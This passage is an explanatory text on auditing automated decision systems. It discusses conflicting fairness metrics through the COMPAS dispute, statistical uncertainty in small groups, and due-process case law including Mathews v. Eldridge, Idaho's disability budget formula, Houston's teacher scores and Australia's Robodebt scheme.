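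Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change. They propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on and automatically withdraw the conclusion when a key condition is no longer met. For a penetration test, connecting a new outside tool would be an obvious reason to withdraw a conclusion.

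## Fairness measures and why they conflict

The benefits agency's detector wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants overall, but it might wrongly flag 3% of those in one ethnic group and 12% of those in another. To find out, an auditor fills in a separate table of true and false flags for each group and compares the rates. The auditor can compare the groups in several ways, and a system that passes one comparison often has to fail another.

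### The main measures

| Measure | What has to be the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (also "demographic" or "statistical" parity) | The share of people the system selects or flags |
| Equal error rates (closely related to "equalized odds") | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
| Equal predictive value ("predictive parity") | The share of flagged people who are truly positive |
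| Calibration | The share of people with a given score who are truly positive |

US employment regulators compare selection rates using a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They divide one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio, and they treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7. New York City's law on automated hiring tools also relies on the impact ratio. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that fairness researchers now apply the four-fifths rule well beyond employment.

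The result can depend on which outcome the auditor counts. If a firm keeps 98% of men and 90% of women after a trial period, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold, yet women lose their jobs five times as often as men.

A low ratio also doesn't prove that the employer did anything wrong. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that the requirement would have been legal if the job had needed it.

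### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It treated scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk". Its error analysis covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

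| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher risk. The difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 25, so chance can't explain it.

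Northpointe, the developer, pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way whatever the defendant's race. The company argued that unequal error rates naturally follow when an unbiased score is applied to groups with different distributions of scores. *Response to ProPublica*, which the company published under its later name, Equivant, also accuses the reporters of using badly specified regressions and misdefining terms. ProPublica answered that a score can look unbiased to the judge and still be biased from the defendant's point of view.

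Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, sided with Northpointe in September 2016. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they objected that the company had designed these scores for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. They also objected to merging the medium and high categories, and argued that a difference in average scores is not in itself bias. In their own analysis, similar shares of each race reoffended at each risk level: 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% with medium scores, and 73% and 75% with high scores.

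The objection about pretrial defendants is a better criticism of Broward County than of the audit, because the county used the scores before trial. Merging the categories also did not create the gap. When ProPublica counted only high scores as higher risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend were still three times as likely as white ones to be in that category. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found unequal error rates between Black and white defendants across the range of cutoffs, and a gap in false positives even among defendants with few previous offences.

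ProPublica also made a mistake in its reply to the company. It wrote that 45% of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones, but these are the percentages of defendants who did not reoffend that had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, the gap is reversed, with 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants not reoffending.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious error that had gone unnoticed for three years. The reporters had correctly dropped people with less than two years of records who had not reoffended, but had kept 998 such people who had reoffended. This inflated the overall base rate from 36% to 45%. In the corrected data, the base rates are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the predictive values fall to 55% and 49%.

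The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact, because the false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the correction affected none of them. It slightly weakens the developer's defence. The difference in predictive value was small enough in the original data to be due to chance, but it is about 6 points in the corrected data (95% interval roughly 2 to 10). Barenstein notes that both Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had used the same faulty data without noticing the problem.

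### Why the rates can't all be equal

Chouldechova showed that the measures on the two sides of this dispute are mathematically linked. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them and wrongly flags *N*(1 − *p*)FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. By the definition of positive predictive value (PPV), the number of wrong flags divided by the number of right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

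FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Reoffend | 1,500 (50%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| Correctly flagged | 975 | 780 |
| Wrongly flagged | 650 | 520 |
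| Do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The designer can't close this gap without creating another. If the designer lowered Group A's false positive rate to 29% while keeping the PPV at 60%, the tool would miss 57% of the reoffenders in Group A, compared with 35% in Group B. If the tool instead had Group B's error rates in both groups, 69% of the people flagged in Group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in Group B.

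Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They require calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are truly positive. They also require the average score of truly positive people to be the same in both groups, and likewise for truly negative people. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

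*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, or *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*.

The same *x* and *y* can satisfy this equation for two different base rates only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the score predicts perfectly.

A tool can satisfy all the conditions at once if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Even with equal base rates, a badly designed tool can still violate them. For yes/no flags, a tool that never flags anyone wrongly also avoids the conflict, even if it misses some people it should flag.

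Different base rates explain much, but not all, of the gap in COMPAS false positive rates. In ProPublica's original data, they would make the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white rate if both groups had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones.

Equal selection rates also conflict with the other measures. If a useful tool has the same error rates in both groups, it will flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three main notions of fairness between groups: the same distribution of scores, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. They trace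 the dispute to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers working on educational and employment tests proposed definitions of fairness and found them incompatible.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a related result that equal selection rates force a large error on at least one group. The size of that error depends on the gap between the groups' base rates. If a tool flags 45% of both Group A and Group B, it must be wrong about at least 5% of the people in each.

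### Settling for approximate equality

Few auditors would insist on exactly equal rates. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allow small differences in *The Possibility of Fairness* and find many possible models with nearly equal FPR, FNR and PPV across groups. Their evidence includes experiments on five real datasets.

The worked example shows how this is possible. If Group B stays the same but Group A's PPV is 65% instead of 60% and its FNR is 40% instead of 35%, Group A's false positive rate falls from 43% to 32%. Every measure is then within five points of Group B's. If the groups' PPVs and FNRs can differ by only one point, their false positive rates still differ by 12 points.

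By the same arithmetic, the base rates in the COMPAS data did not make a gap of 21 points unavoidable. Black and white defendants could have been within five points of each other on all three measures if COMPAS had missed 53% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%, and 64% of the Black defendants it rated higher risk had reoffended. Its scores may not have been informative enough to achieve this, and many people would not accept missing more reoffenders to narrow the gap.

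Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that their conditions can be approximately met only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise shows that the impossibility weakens smoothly as the conditions loosen. These results are compatible with Bell and colleagues' findings, since base rates that differ by ten points may be close enough when the tolerance is five.

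Bell and colleagues also found that limiting how many people the tool can select often makes approximate fairness easier to achieve. If a tool flags very few people, both groups' false positive rates are near zero, so they can't be many points apart. But their ratio need not shrink. If the groups have base rates of 50% and 40% and the same PPV and FNR, Group A's false positive rate is always 1.5 times Group B's, whether the rates are 43% and 29% or 3.3% and 2.2%. A tool may therefore pass if the auditor reports the difference between the rates but fail if the auditor reports their ratio.

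### Choosing by the costs of errors

Some critics think equal error rates are the wrong goal. Suppose a tool knows each defendant's true risk, which is either 30% or 70%, and flags everyone at 70%. Half of Group A and a quarter of Group B are at 70%, which again gives base rates of 50% and 40%. The false positive rate is 30% in Group A but 12.5% in Group B, although the tool treats people with the same risk identically. Equalising the rates by flagging more people in Group B would mean flagging some with a 30% risk, while people in Group A with the same risk would not be flagged. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore argue that accurate prediction can be expected to produce different error rates, and that such differences are a poor test for discrimination.

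*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) instead weighs the harm of detention against the violent crime it prevents. If detaining one person does as much harm as *c* violent crimes, a judge should detain anyone whose probability of committing a violent crime exceeds *c*, whatever their race. The best rule that also equalises detention rates or false positive rates across races generally needs a different cutoff for each race, such as 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white ones. In the Broward County data, equalising these rates could substantially reduce public safety, while considering only safety could produce stark racial disparities.

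People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff would be about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and 6% at a ratio of 15. The calculation by Corbett-Davies and colleagues also assumes that detention is equally harmful for everyone and leaves out long-term effects on communities. Similarly, according to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), standard fairness measures implicitly treat a positive decision as equally good or bad for people with different outcomes, whereas a loan may help a borrower who can repay it and ruin one who can't.

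A single cutoff can also be unfair if the risk estimates behind it are unfair, even when those estimates are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood. Suppose half the residents of one area have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. A score of 20% for everyone is calibrated, but a bank with a 10% cutoff will refuse all of them, including the half whose risk is only 5%. If most of the residents belong to a minority, the bank can use this calibrated score to discriminate against that minority.

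Ignoring group membership can also make estimates less accurate. ProPublica found that 61% of men with high COMPAS scores reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with high scores. An auditor who checked calibration only by race would have missed this difference. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Arrests are not crimes

The conflict depends on a difference in base rates, and policing may account for part of that difference. COMPAS data record arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose 60% of both groups reoffend, but police arrest five in six reoffenders from Group A and two in three from Group B. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 40%, as in the worked example, even though both groups reoffend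 at the same rate.

The arrest data alone can't distinguish this from a real difference in offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest using outcomes that are less sensitive to policing, such as arrests for violent crime, since police are more likely to treat the races differently over minor offences like drug use. ProPublica also analysed the separate COMPAS score for violent crime, and again Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated higher-risk. But only 20% of the people predicted to commit violent crimes were later arrested for one.

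Errors in the data can also make a system look fairer than it is. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) warns that a system's true fairness may differ greatly from what biased data suggest, especially if the gap between the concept and its measurement varies between groups. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges that there is no reliable ground truth for COMPAS and uses the data only for a technical comparison with earlier work. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a hiring example in which researchers resampled the data to equalise base rates. The result appeared fair on traditional measures, but data from an audit study showed that an absolute disparity of about 10% remained.

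### Does a formula measure fairness?

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach made a broader criticism in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Nobody can observe a defendant's "risk" directly, so analysts infer it from observable evidence such as arrests, and the inference may be invalid. Fairness is also unobservable, and it is an essentially contested concept, which means that people disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it. Someone who thinks fairness requires judges to treat equal scores equally will favour calibration, while someone who thinks people who won't reoffend should face the same risk of punishment whatever their race will favour equal false positive rates. Even if both agree to report false positive rates, they may still disagree about whether the tool is fair. Chouldechova similarly calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

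Adding more measures doesn't solve the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy every criterion on any finite list and still violate another one. Roughly, each criterion compares one average between the groups, and groups can match on any finite number of averages without being identical. The theorem doesn't show that the violated criterion would matter to anyone, so it is a better reason to distrust certificates of fairness than to conclude that a particular system is unfair.

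A reported disparity can be useful even if it doesn't define fairness. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about what the error rates meant, but both could calculate them from the same table. Barenstein could find the mistake because the data were public. Outsiders can't run such checks on a developer's statement that it takes fairness seriously. The companies named in *Gender Shades* also reduced their error rates without anyone first settling what fairness in face analysis means.

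The case for reporting disparities is therefore stronger than the case for setting a pass mark. A large gap justifies examining the labels, the cutoff and the harm from each kind of error, much as a low impact ratio leads a court to ask whether an employer's requirement is necessary. But a regulator who requires equality on one measure is choosing one idea of fairness over others and must defend that choice on moral or legal grounds.

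### Small groups

Even an undisputed measure can be too imprecise to use. Suppose an auditor has records for 40 people in a group with the same base rate as Group B. Sixteen reoffended. The tool flagged ten of those 16 and seven of the other 24.

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 17 of 40 | 43% | 29% to 58% |
| False positive rate | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15% to 49% |
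| False negative rate | 6 of 16 | 38% | 18% to 61% |
| Positive predictive value | 10 of 17 | 59% | 36% to 78% |

The interval for the false positive rate includes both the 29% and the 43% from the worked example, so the auditor couldn't tell which of those two groups this one resembles. Error rates are less certain than the share flagged because each is calculated from only part of the group.

Impact ratios have the same weakness. If an employer selects 12 of 40 applicants from one group and 400 of 1,000 from another, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But its 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 1.21, so the smaller group may be at a severe disadvantage or even a slight advantage. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval would still run from 0.66 to 0.85.

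A fixed threshold therefore produces many wrong verdicts. If the true selection rate is 40% for everyone, a group of 40 has about a 13% chance of failing the four-fifths rule by luck. If the group's true rate is only 28%, a ratio of 0.7, it still has a 32% chance of passing. (Both figures treat the larger group's 40% as exact.)

Combining categories makes this worse. If 80 of an employer's 1,000 applicants belong to one ethnic group, perhaps 40 of those are women and 10 are women over 50. An auditor who looks at race and sex only separately can miss a problem that mainly affects women of one race, as *Gender Shades* demonstrated. But each division leaves fewer people per group and creates more groups to compare. Among 20 independent groups of 40 people, all with a true selection rate of 40%, there is about a 94% chance that at least one has an observed rate below 32%, four-fifths of the true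 rate. Using the group with the highest observed rate as the reference adds to the problem, because a small group may have the highest rate by chance.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, reports that standard measures often flag small combined groups because of noise, while rigid thresholds miss real disparities in large ones. His method adapts the statistical test to the size of the group and identifies when the data are too sparse to show a disparity of a given size. For a group of 40 and a reference rate of 40%, an ordinary test would usually detect a disparity only if the group's true rate were about 20% or lower. A finding of no significant disparity in such a group is therefore very weak evidence of equal treatment.

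Chance in training can also change a model's error rates. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the error rates for each group varied radically between models trained on the COMPAS data. A method that combined many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 points. A developer who retrains a system may therefore change its measured disparity without trying to.

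Auditors can get more data on a small group by pooling several years of records, if the system hasn't changed much, or by including more of the group's members in a controlled test. If neither is possible, publishing the group's counts and intervals is better than leaving the group out, because another auditor can combine them with later data.

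## Due process: evidence from court cases and appeals

The benefits agency could cut its detector's false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% and still stop payments to 99 honest claimants. Each of them would need to know why the money had stopped and how to get it back, however low the error rate. Due process is meant to meet these needs through notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision before an impartial person who can change it. The agency also needs legal authority for the decision, which lawyers often treat as a separate requirement.

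The US Constitution forbids governments from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process, and courts count existing benefits and many public jobs as property. The rule doesn't apply to most private companies.

### How the American test uses error rates

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out the test American courts use to decide how much process a person is due. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the opinion. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it thought his disability had ended. He replied that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled, but it stopped his benefits anyway. He argued that he should have had a hearing first, a right the Court had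 given welfare recipients in 1970.

The test has three factors: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the current procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much extra safeguards would help; and what those safeguards would cost the government. The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so an interruption usually does less harm than it would to someone on welfare. Because most decisions rested on doctors' written reports, the Court also thought live testimony would add little. Before benefits stopped, claimants could learn the agency's reasons, have a representative examine the file, and respond in writing. They could then get a full hearing afterwards, with back payments if they won.

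Because the test considers the risk of a wrong decision, the two sides argued about how often the agency's decisions were reversed.

| Reversal rate | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 58.6% | Reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed |
| 12.2% | All denials |
| 3.3% | All denials, leaving out reversals at the reconsideration stage |

The Court called these figures relevant but "certainly not controlling". Claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination, so a reversal didn't prove that the original decision was wrong on the evidence then available. This is a good reason to be cautious about all three figures. But the Court also described the 12.2% as the overall rate of error, which counts every unappealed denial as correct.

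### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution. About 3,600 people were in the programme when a group of them sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Each year, an assessor recorded a person's needs on a form, and software converted the answers into a spending limit. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation for one woman, which started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments.

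The plaintiffs complained that the state had cut their budgets without explaining why, used an unreliable formula and offered no fair way to appeal. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the lawsuit alleged the state had made cuts of up to 40% and refused to disclose the formula, which it called a trade secret.

The state started with 3,512 records to build the formula but could use only 733. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous, and many others lacked essential data or had identity numbers that matched nobody. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. The state argued that the remaining sample was statistically significant, but the court replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too. One region was also substantially under-represented, which a significance test would not reveal.

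State officials estimated that the formula gave inadequate budgets to 10% to 15% of participants. They pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but an average gives little information about the hundreds of people whose budgets were too small. The state had never counted them. Staff used to reconsider budgets on request, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed before the state abolished the process. That rate is compatible with the officials' estimate if about a fifth of participants asked for reconsideration, since 62% of a fifth is about 12%.

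With that many errors, the appeal process mattered, but it was weak. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. People who lost this first review received no reasons. At the later hearing, they couldn't use the booklet containing their assessment scores, because its publisher held the copyright. Yet assessors copied those scores by hand across many pages, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal.

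In March 2016, the court ruled that the formula's unreliability and the weak appeal process violated due process. It ordered the state to improve the formula and test it regularly, define "health and safety", let people use their assessment scores in appeals, and find each person a suitable representative before confirming a cut. The court said it was not requiring perfection, but didn't specify an acceptable error rate.

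The state then agreed to replace the formula, aiming for 2019. It chose another assessment tool, but the publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. A judge ruled in 2023 that withholding the manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher then stopped working with the state. In its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in civil contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, although it accepted that officials had made serious efforts to comply. In January 2026, nearly ten years after the original ruling, the department was "back to square one", according to a memo in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

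### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many teachers by how much their pupils' test scores grew compared with the Texas average. A private company, SAS, divided each teacher's result by its standard error and sorted the resulting scores into five categories, the lowest for scores below −2. If the standard error is right, about 2.3% of exactly average teachers will fall into that category by chance in any year. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it defined as ineffective using these scores.

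The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). It complained that teachers who faced dismissal couldn't check their scores. SAS kept its program secret from the teachers and the district, which never audited the results. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) notes that the teachers' expert failed to reproduce the scores despite having far more access than any teacher. Even if a teacher proved a mistake, the district would not correct it promptly. It told teachers that a correction would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and could change other teachers' scores.

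The judge compared the Houston case to one in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to their own test of the samples. The judge similarly found that the Houston teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and he allowed their procedural claim to go forward.

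He rejected all their other claims, including the argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising pupils' test results. The judge wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He distinguished whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from whether a correctly calculated score measured good teaching, and auditors need to make the same distinction. The teachers were entitled to check the calculation, but they had no constitutional right to a better measure.

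The district settled before trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs. SAS didn't have to reveal its program, because the judge had said the proper remedy for an unconstitutional policy was to overturn the policy and keep the trade secrets protected.

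### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. It took people's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over two-week periods and compared the result with what people had reported. Anyone who didn't explain a discrepancy received a debt. Michigan's fraud-detection system averaged wages in much the same way.

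As in Michigan, people who had reported their income accurately could appear to have been overpaid. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) observed that many recipients had casual or intermittent work, so their average income was unlikely to match what they earned in a given fortnight.

Recipients brought a class action in 2019, and the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. The government had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Murphy declared that debts were "not validly made" when officials relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a steady income.

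Many people had already challenged their debts successfully. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had continued the scheme even though its own appeals tribunal had ruled against averaging many times and it had received legal advice that the practice was unlawful. The tribunal could correct an individual debt, but the agency kept using the same method on everyone else.

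The government stopped basing debts solely on averaging in November 2019. In 2020, it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, when he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, then uncovered new evidence and concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In June 2026, Beach replaced the earlier settlement with one worth A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to The New Daily (2026).

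### Statistical error and legal error

Robodebt produced both statistical and legal errors. A statistical error is a wrong answer in a particular case, such as a debt for money the person didn't owe, while a legal error is a decision the law doesn't permit, whether or not the answer is right. For someone with steady wages, averaging gives the correct income for every fortnight, so the scheme could calculate a real overpayment exactly. The debt was still invalid if officials had no evidence that the wages were steady.

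Suppose an auditor had reviewed 400 of these debts and found that the amount was correct in 300. The statistical error rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 29%. But if all 400 rested solely on averaging, every one was legally invalid. The auditor would have learned this by comparing the method with the statute, and a larger sample would not have helped.

The Houston judge accepted that the district could lawfully use a measure that misjudged some good teachers. But in Idaho, evidence of statistical error helped prove a legal violation, because the state knew that many budgets were inadequate and neither tested the formula properly nor gave people a fair chance to correct its errors.

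### What legal scholars have proposed

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argues that programmers can change the law by accident when they translate it into code. She describes how programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into a benefits system in Colorado. Nobody had voted on these rules or given the public a chance to comment. Among other safeguards, she proposes that systems record which rules they applied in each case, that agencies test their software and open it to inspection, and that hearing officers explain how far they relied on a computer's answer. By the logic of *Mathews*, even an expensive examination of the software can be worthwhile in a single case, because correcting a faulty rule also prevents errors in later cases.

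An agency can sometimes show that it followed its own rules without disclosing its software. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) suggests cryptographic methods for doing this. Before making any decisions, the agency publishes a coded fingerprint of its program, called a commitment, which reveals nothing about the program but prevents the agency from changing it unnoticed. After a decision, the agency supplies a mathematical proof that the committed program produced the result from the recorded inputs. In Houston, such a proof could have shown, without exposing the code, that SAS had run the same program for every teacher. It would not have detected a pupil's test score entered under the wrong teacher, or a programming error already in the committed version. Similarly, the Robodebt debts would still have been unlawful even with proof that the program had averaged everyone's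 income as designed.

Other scholars put more weight on accuracy. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that machine learning can satisfy due process because the risk of error is a factor in the *Mathews* test, and an algorithm may make fewer errors than officials do. Jerry Mashaw made a related argument in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974). He doubted that individual hearings could ensure accurate decisions in large welfare programmes, and he favoured systematic quality control. A new system that halves wrongful refusals may help more people than an extra hearing that few would request.

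This is a strong argument for spending money on better decisions as well as on appeals, but it depends on someone measuring the errors, which Idaho had not done. It is a weaker argument for withholding reasons. The Supreme Court let the government stop Eldridge's benefits without a prior hearing partly because he could find out the agency's reasons and answer them. Better accuracy also doesn't correct legal errors, such as calculating a debt by a method the law doesn't authorise.

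### What appeals reveal about errors

Agencies can easily count appeals and reversals, but these counts are weak evidence of the overall error rate. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, people appeal 200 of them (2%), and reviewers reverse 100. Even if the reviewers are always right, nobody has checked the other 9,800 decisions, so the error rate could be anywhere from 1% (100 in 10,000), if those are all correct, to 99% (9,900 in 10,000), if they are all wrong. In general, if people appeal a share *a* of decisions and reviewers reverse a share *r* of the appeals, the error rate lies between *ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*).

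A modest random sample greatly narrows the range. If the agency re-examines 400 of the 9,800 unappealed decisions and finds 40 wrong, the estimated overall error rate is 10.8%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 14%. The agency can't assume that people who were wronged would have appealed. In Michigan, claimants had appealed fewer than one in ten fraud findings, yet the state agency later overturned 70% of the rest.

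A low appeal rate may mean that people are satisfied, or that they can't understand the notice, don't know they can appeal or have nobody to help. An Idaho service coordinator testified that an appeal took hours of gathering documents and preparing witnesses, that most of her clients couldn't read the notice, and that none could have appealed alone. Murphy wrote that many of the people pursued under Robodebt were ill-equipped to challenge their debts. An agency can also make appeals disappear by removing a way to appeal, as Idaho did when it abolished reconsideration.

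Reversal rates are just as ambiguous. A rate of 60% could mean that the original decisions are poor, that only people with strong cases appeal, or that appellants bring new evidence. A rate of 5% could mean that the decisions are good or that reviewers defer to them. Auditors can learn more by recording why each decision was reversed, such as a wrong input, new evidence, a misapplied rule or an unlawful rule. They can then check whether the agency corrected the same problem in other cases, which would have revealed far more about Robodebt than the reversal rate.

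### Time to correction

In *Mathews*, about three-quarters of the reversals came at the reconsideration stage, where the median wait was two months. Claimants who needed a hearing waited more than a year after their benefits stopped. The Court reasonably treated the early reversals as less serious, but the 3.3% reversal rate that remained without them understates the harm. If an agency wrongly stops benefits for 1,000 people, then restores them after two months for 750 people and after 13 months for the other 250, the second group is a quarter of the people but accounts for 68% of the lost months (3,250 of 4,750).

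Auditors should therefore report the longest waits as well as the median, and include appeals that are still open, because an average of closed cases leaves out many of the slowest. They should also report whether payments continue during the appeal, since a year's wait does much less harm to someone who still receives the money. In Idaho, an early injunction restored people's previous budgets while the lawsuit continued, which reduced the harm from the long delay in replacing the formula.

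### Testing whether people can use an explanation

American courts have described what an explanation should let people do. In Idaho, a notice had to give people enough detail to prepare a response, and in Houston, teachers needed enough detail to show any error. Auditors can test whether notices do this by putting a known error in each of several realistic files, such as an assessment that records someone as able to dress without help when they can't. They then give the resulting notices to people like those the system affects, along with whatever help those people normally have, and count how many find the error and can say what evidence would correct it.

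If 12 of 40 participants succeed, the success rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of 18% to 45%. Giving another randomly chosen group a revised notice would show whether the revision is better. Testing people this way is more informative than asking whether they found the notice clear, because they may understand every word and still lack the information they need. The Houston expert's attempt to reproduce the scores was a small test of this kind, and if an expert with extra access can't check a score, a teacher almost certainly can't.

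### What auditors can count and what they have to judge

| Requirement | What auditors can check or count | What takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whether the agency sent it, when, and whether it arrived | Whether this person had enough detail and time to respond |
| Reasons | Whether the notice gives the inputs and rules behind the decision, and how many people can find a planted error | Whether the reasons justify this decision |
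| A chance to contest | Whether reviewers can change the decision, how long they take, and how many people have help | Whether the reviewer gave this person's evidence fair consideration |
| Legal authority | Whether the agency can name a law that permits each rule in the software | Whether that law really permits the rule |

The first three judgements concern individual cases, so an auditor can't make them from totals. Lawyers can read a random sample of complete files and report how many decisions they consider unfair, but two lawyers may apply different standards to the same file, so the auditor should measure and publish how often they agree. Legal authority is different because one judgement about a rule usually settles the matter for everyone the agency treated the same way.

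Checklists work best for finding requirements that are missing. Idaho had no written definition of "health and safety", which an auditor could have discovered in an afternoon. Checklists are less reliable when the agency can produce something for each item. Idaho's third draft of its budget notice had boxes for the reason behind a cut, so it would have passed a check for stated reasons. The court rejected it because an assessor could tick a box saying she had "verified" an improvement in someone's condition without saying how, leaving that person with nothing to dispute.

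## Which measures auditors use and which the law requires

Few audits report every measure described so far. Auditors choose among them based on their skills, access and budget, unless a law specifies which to use.

### What auditors say they check

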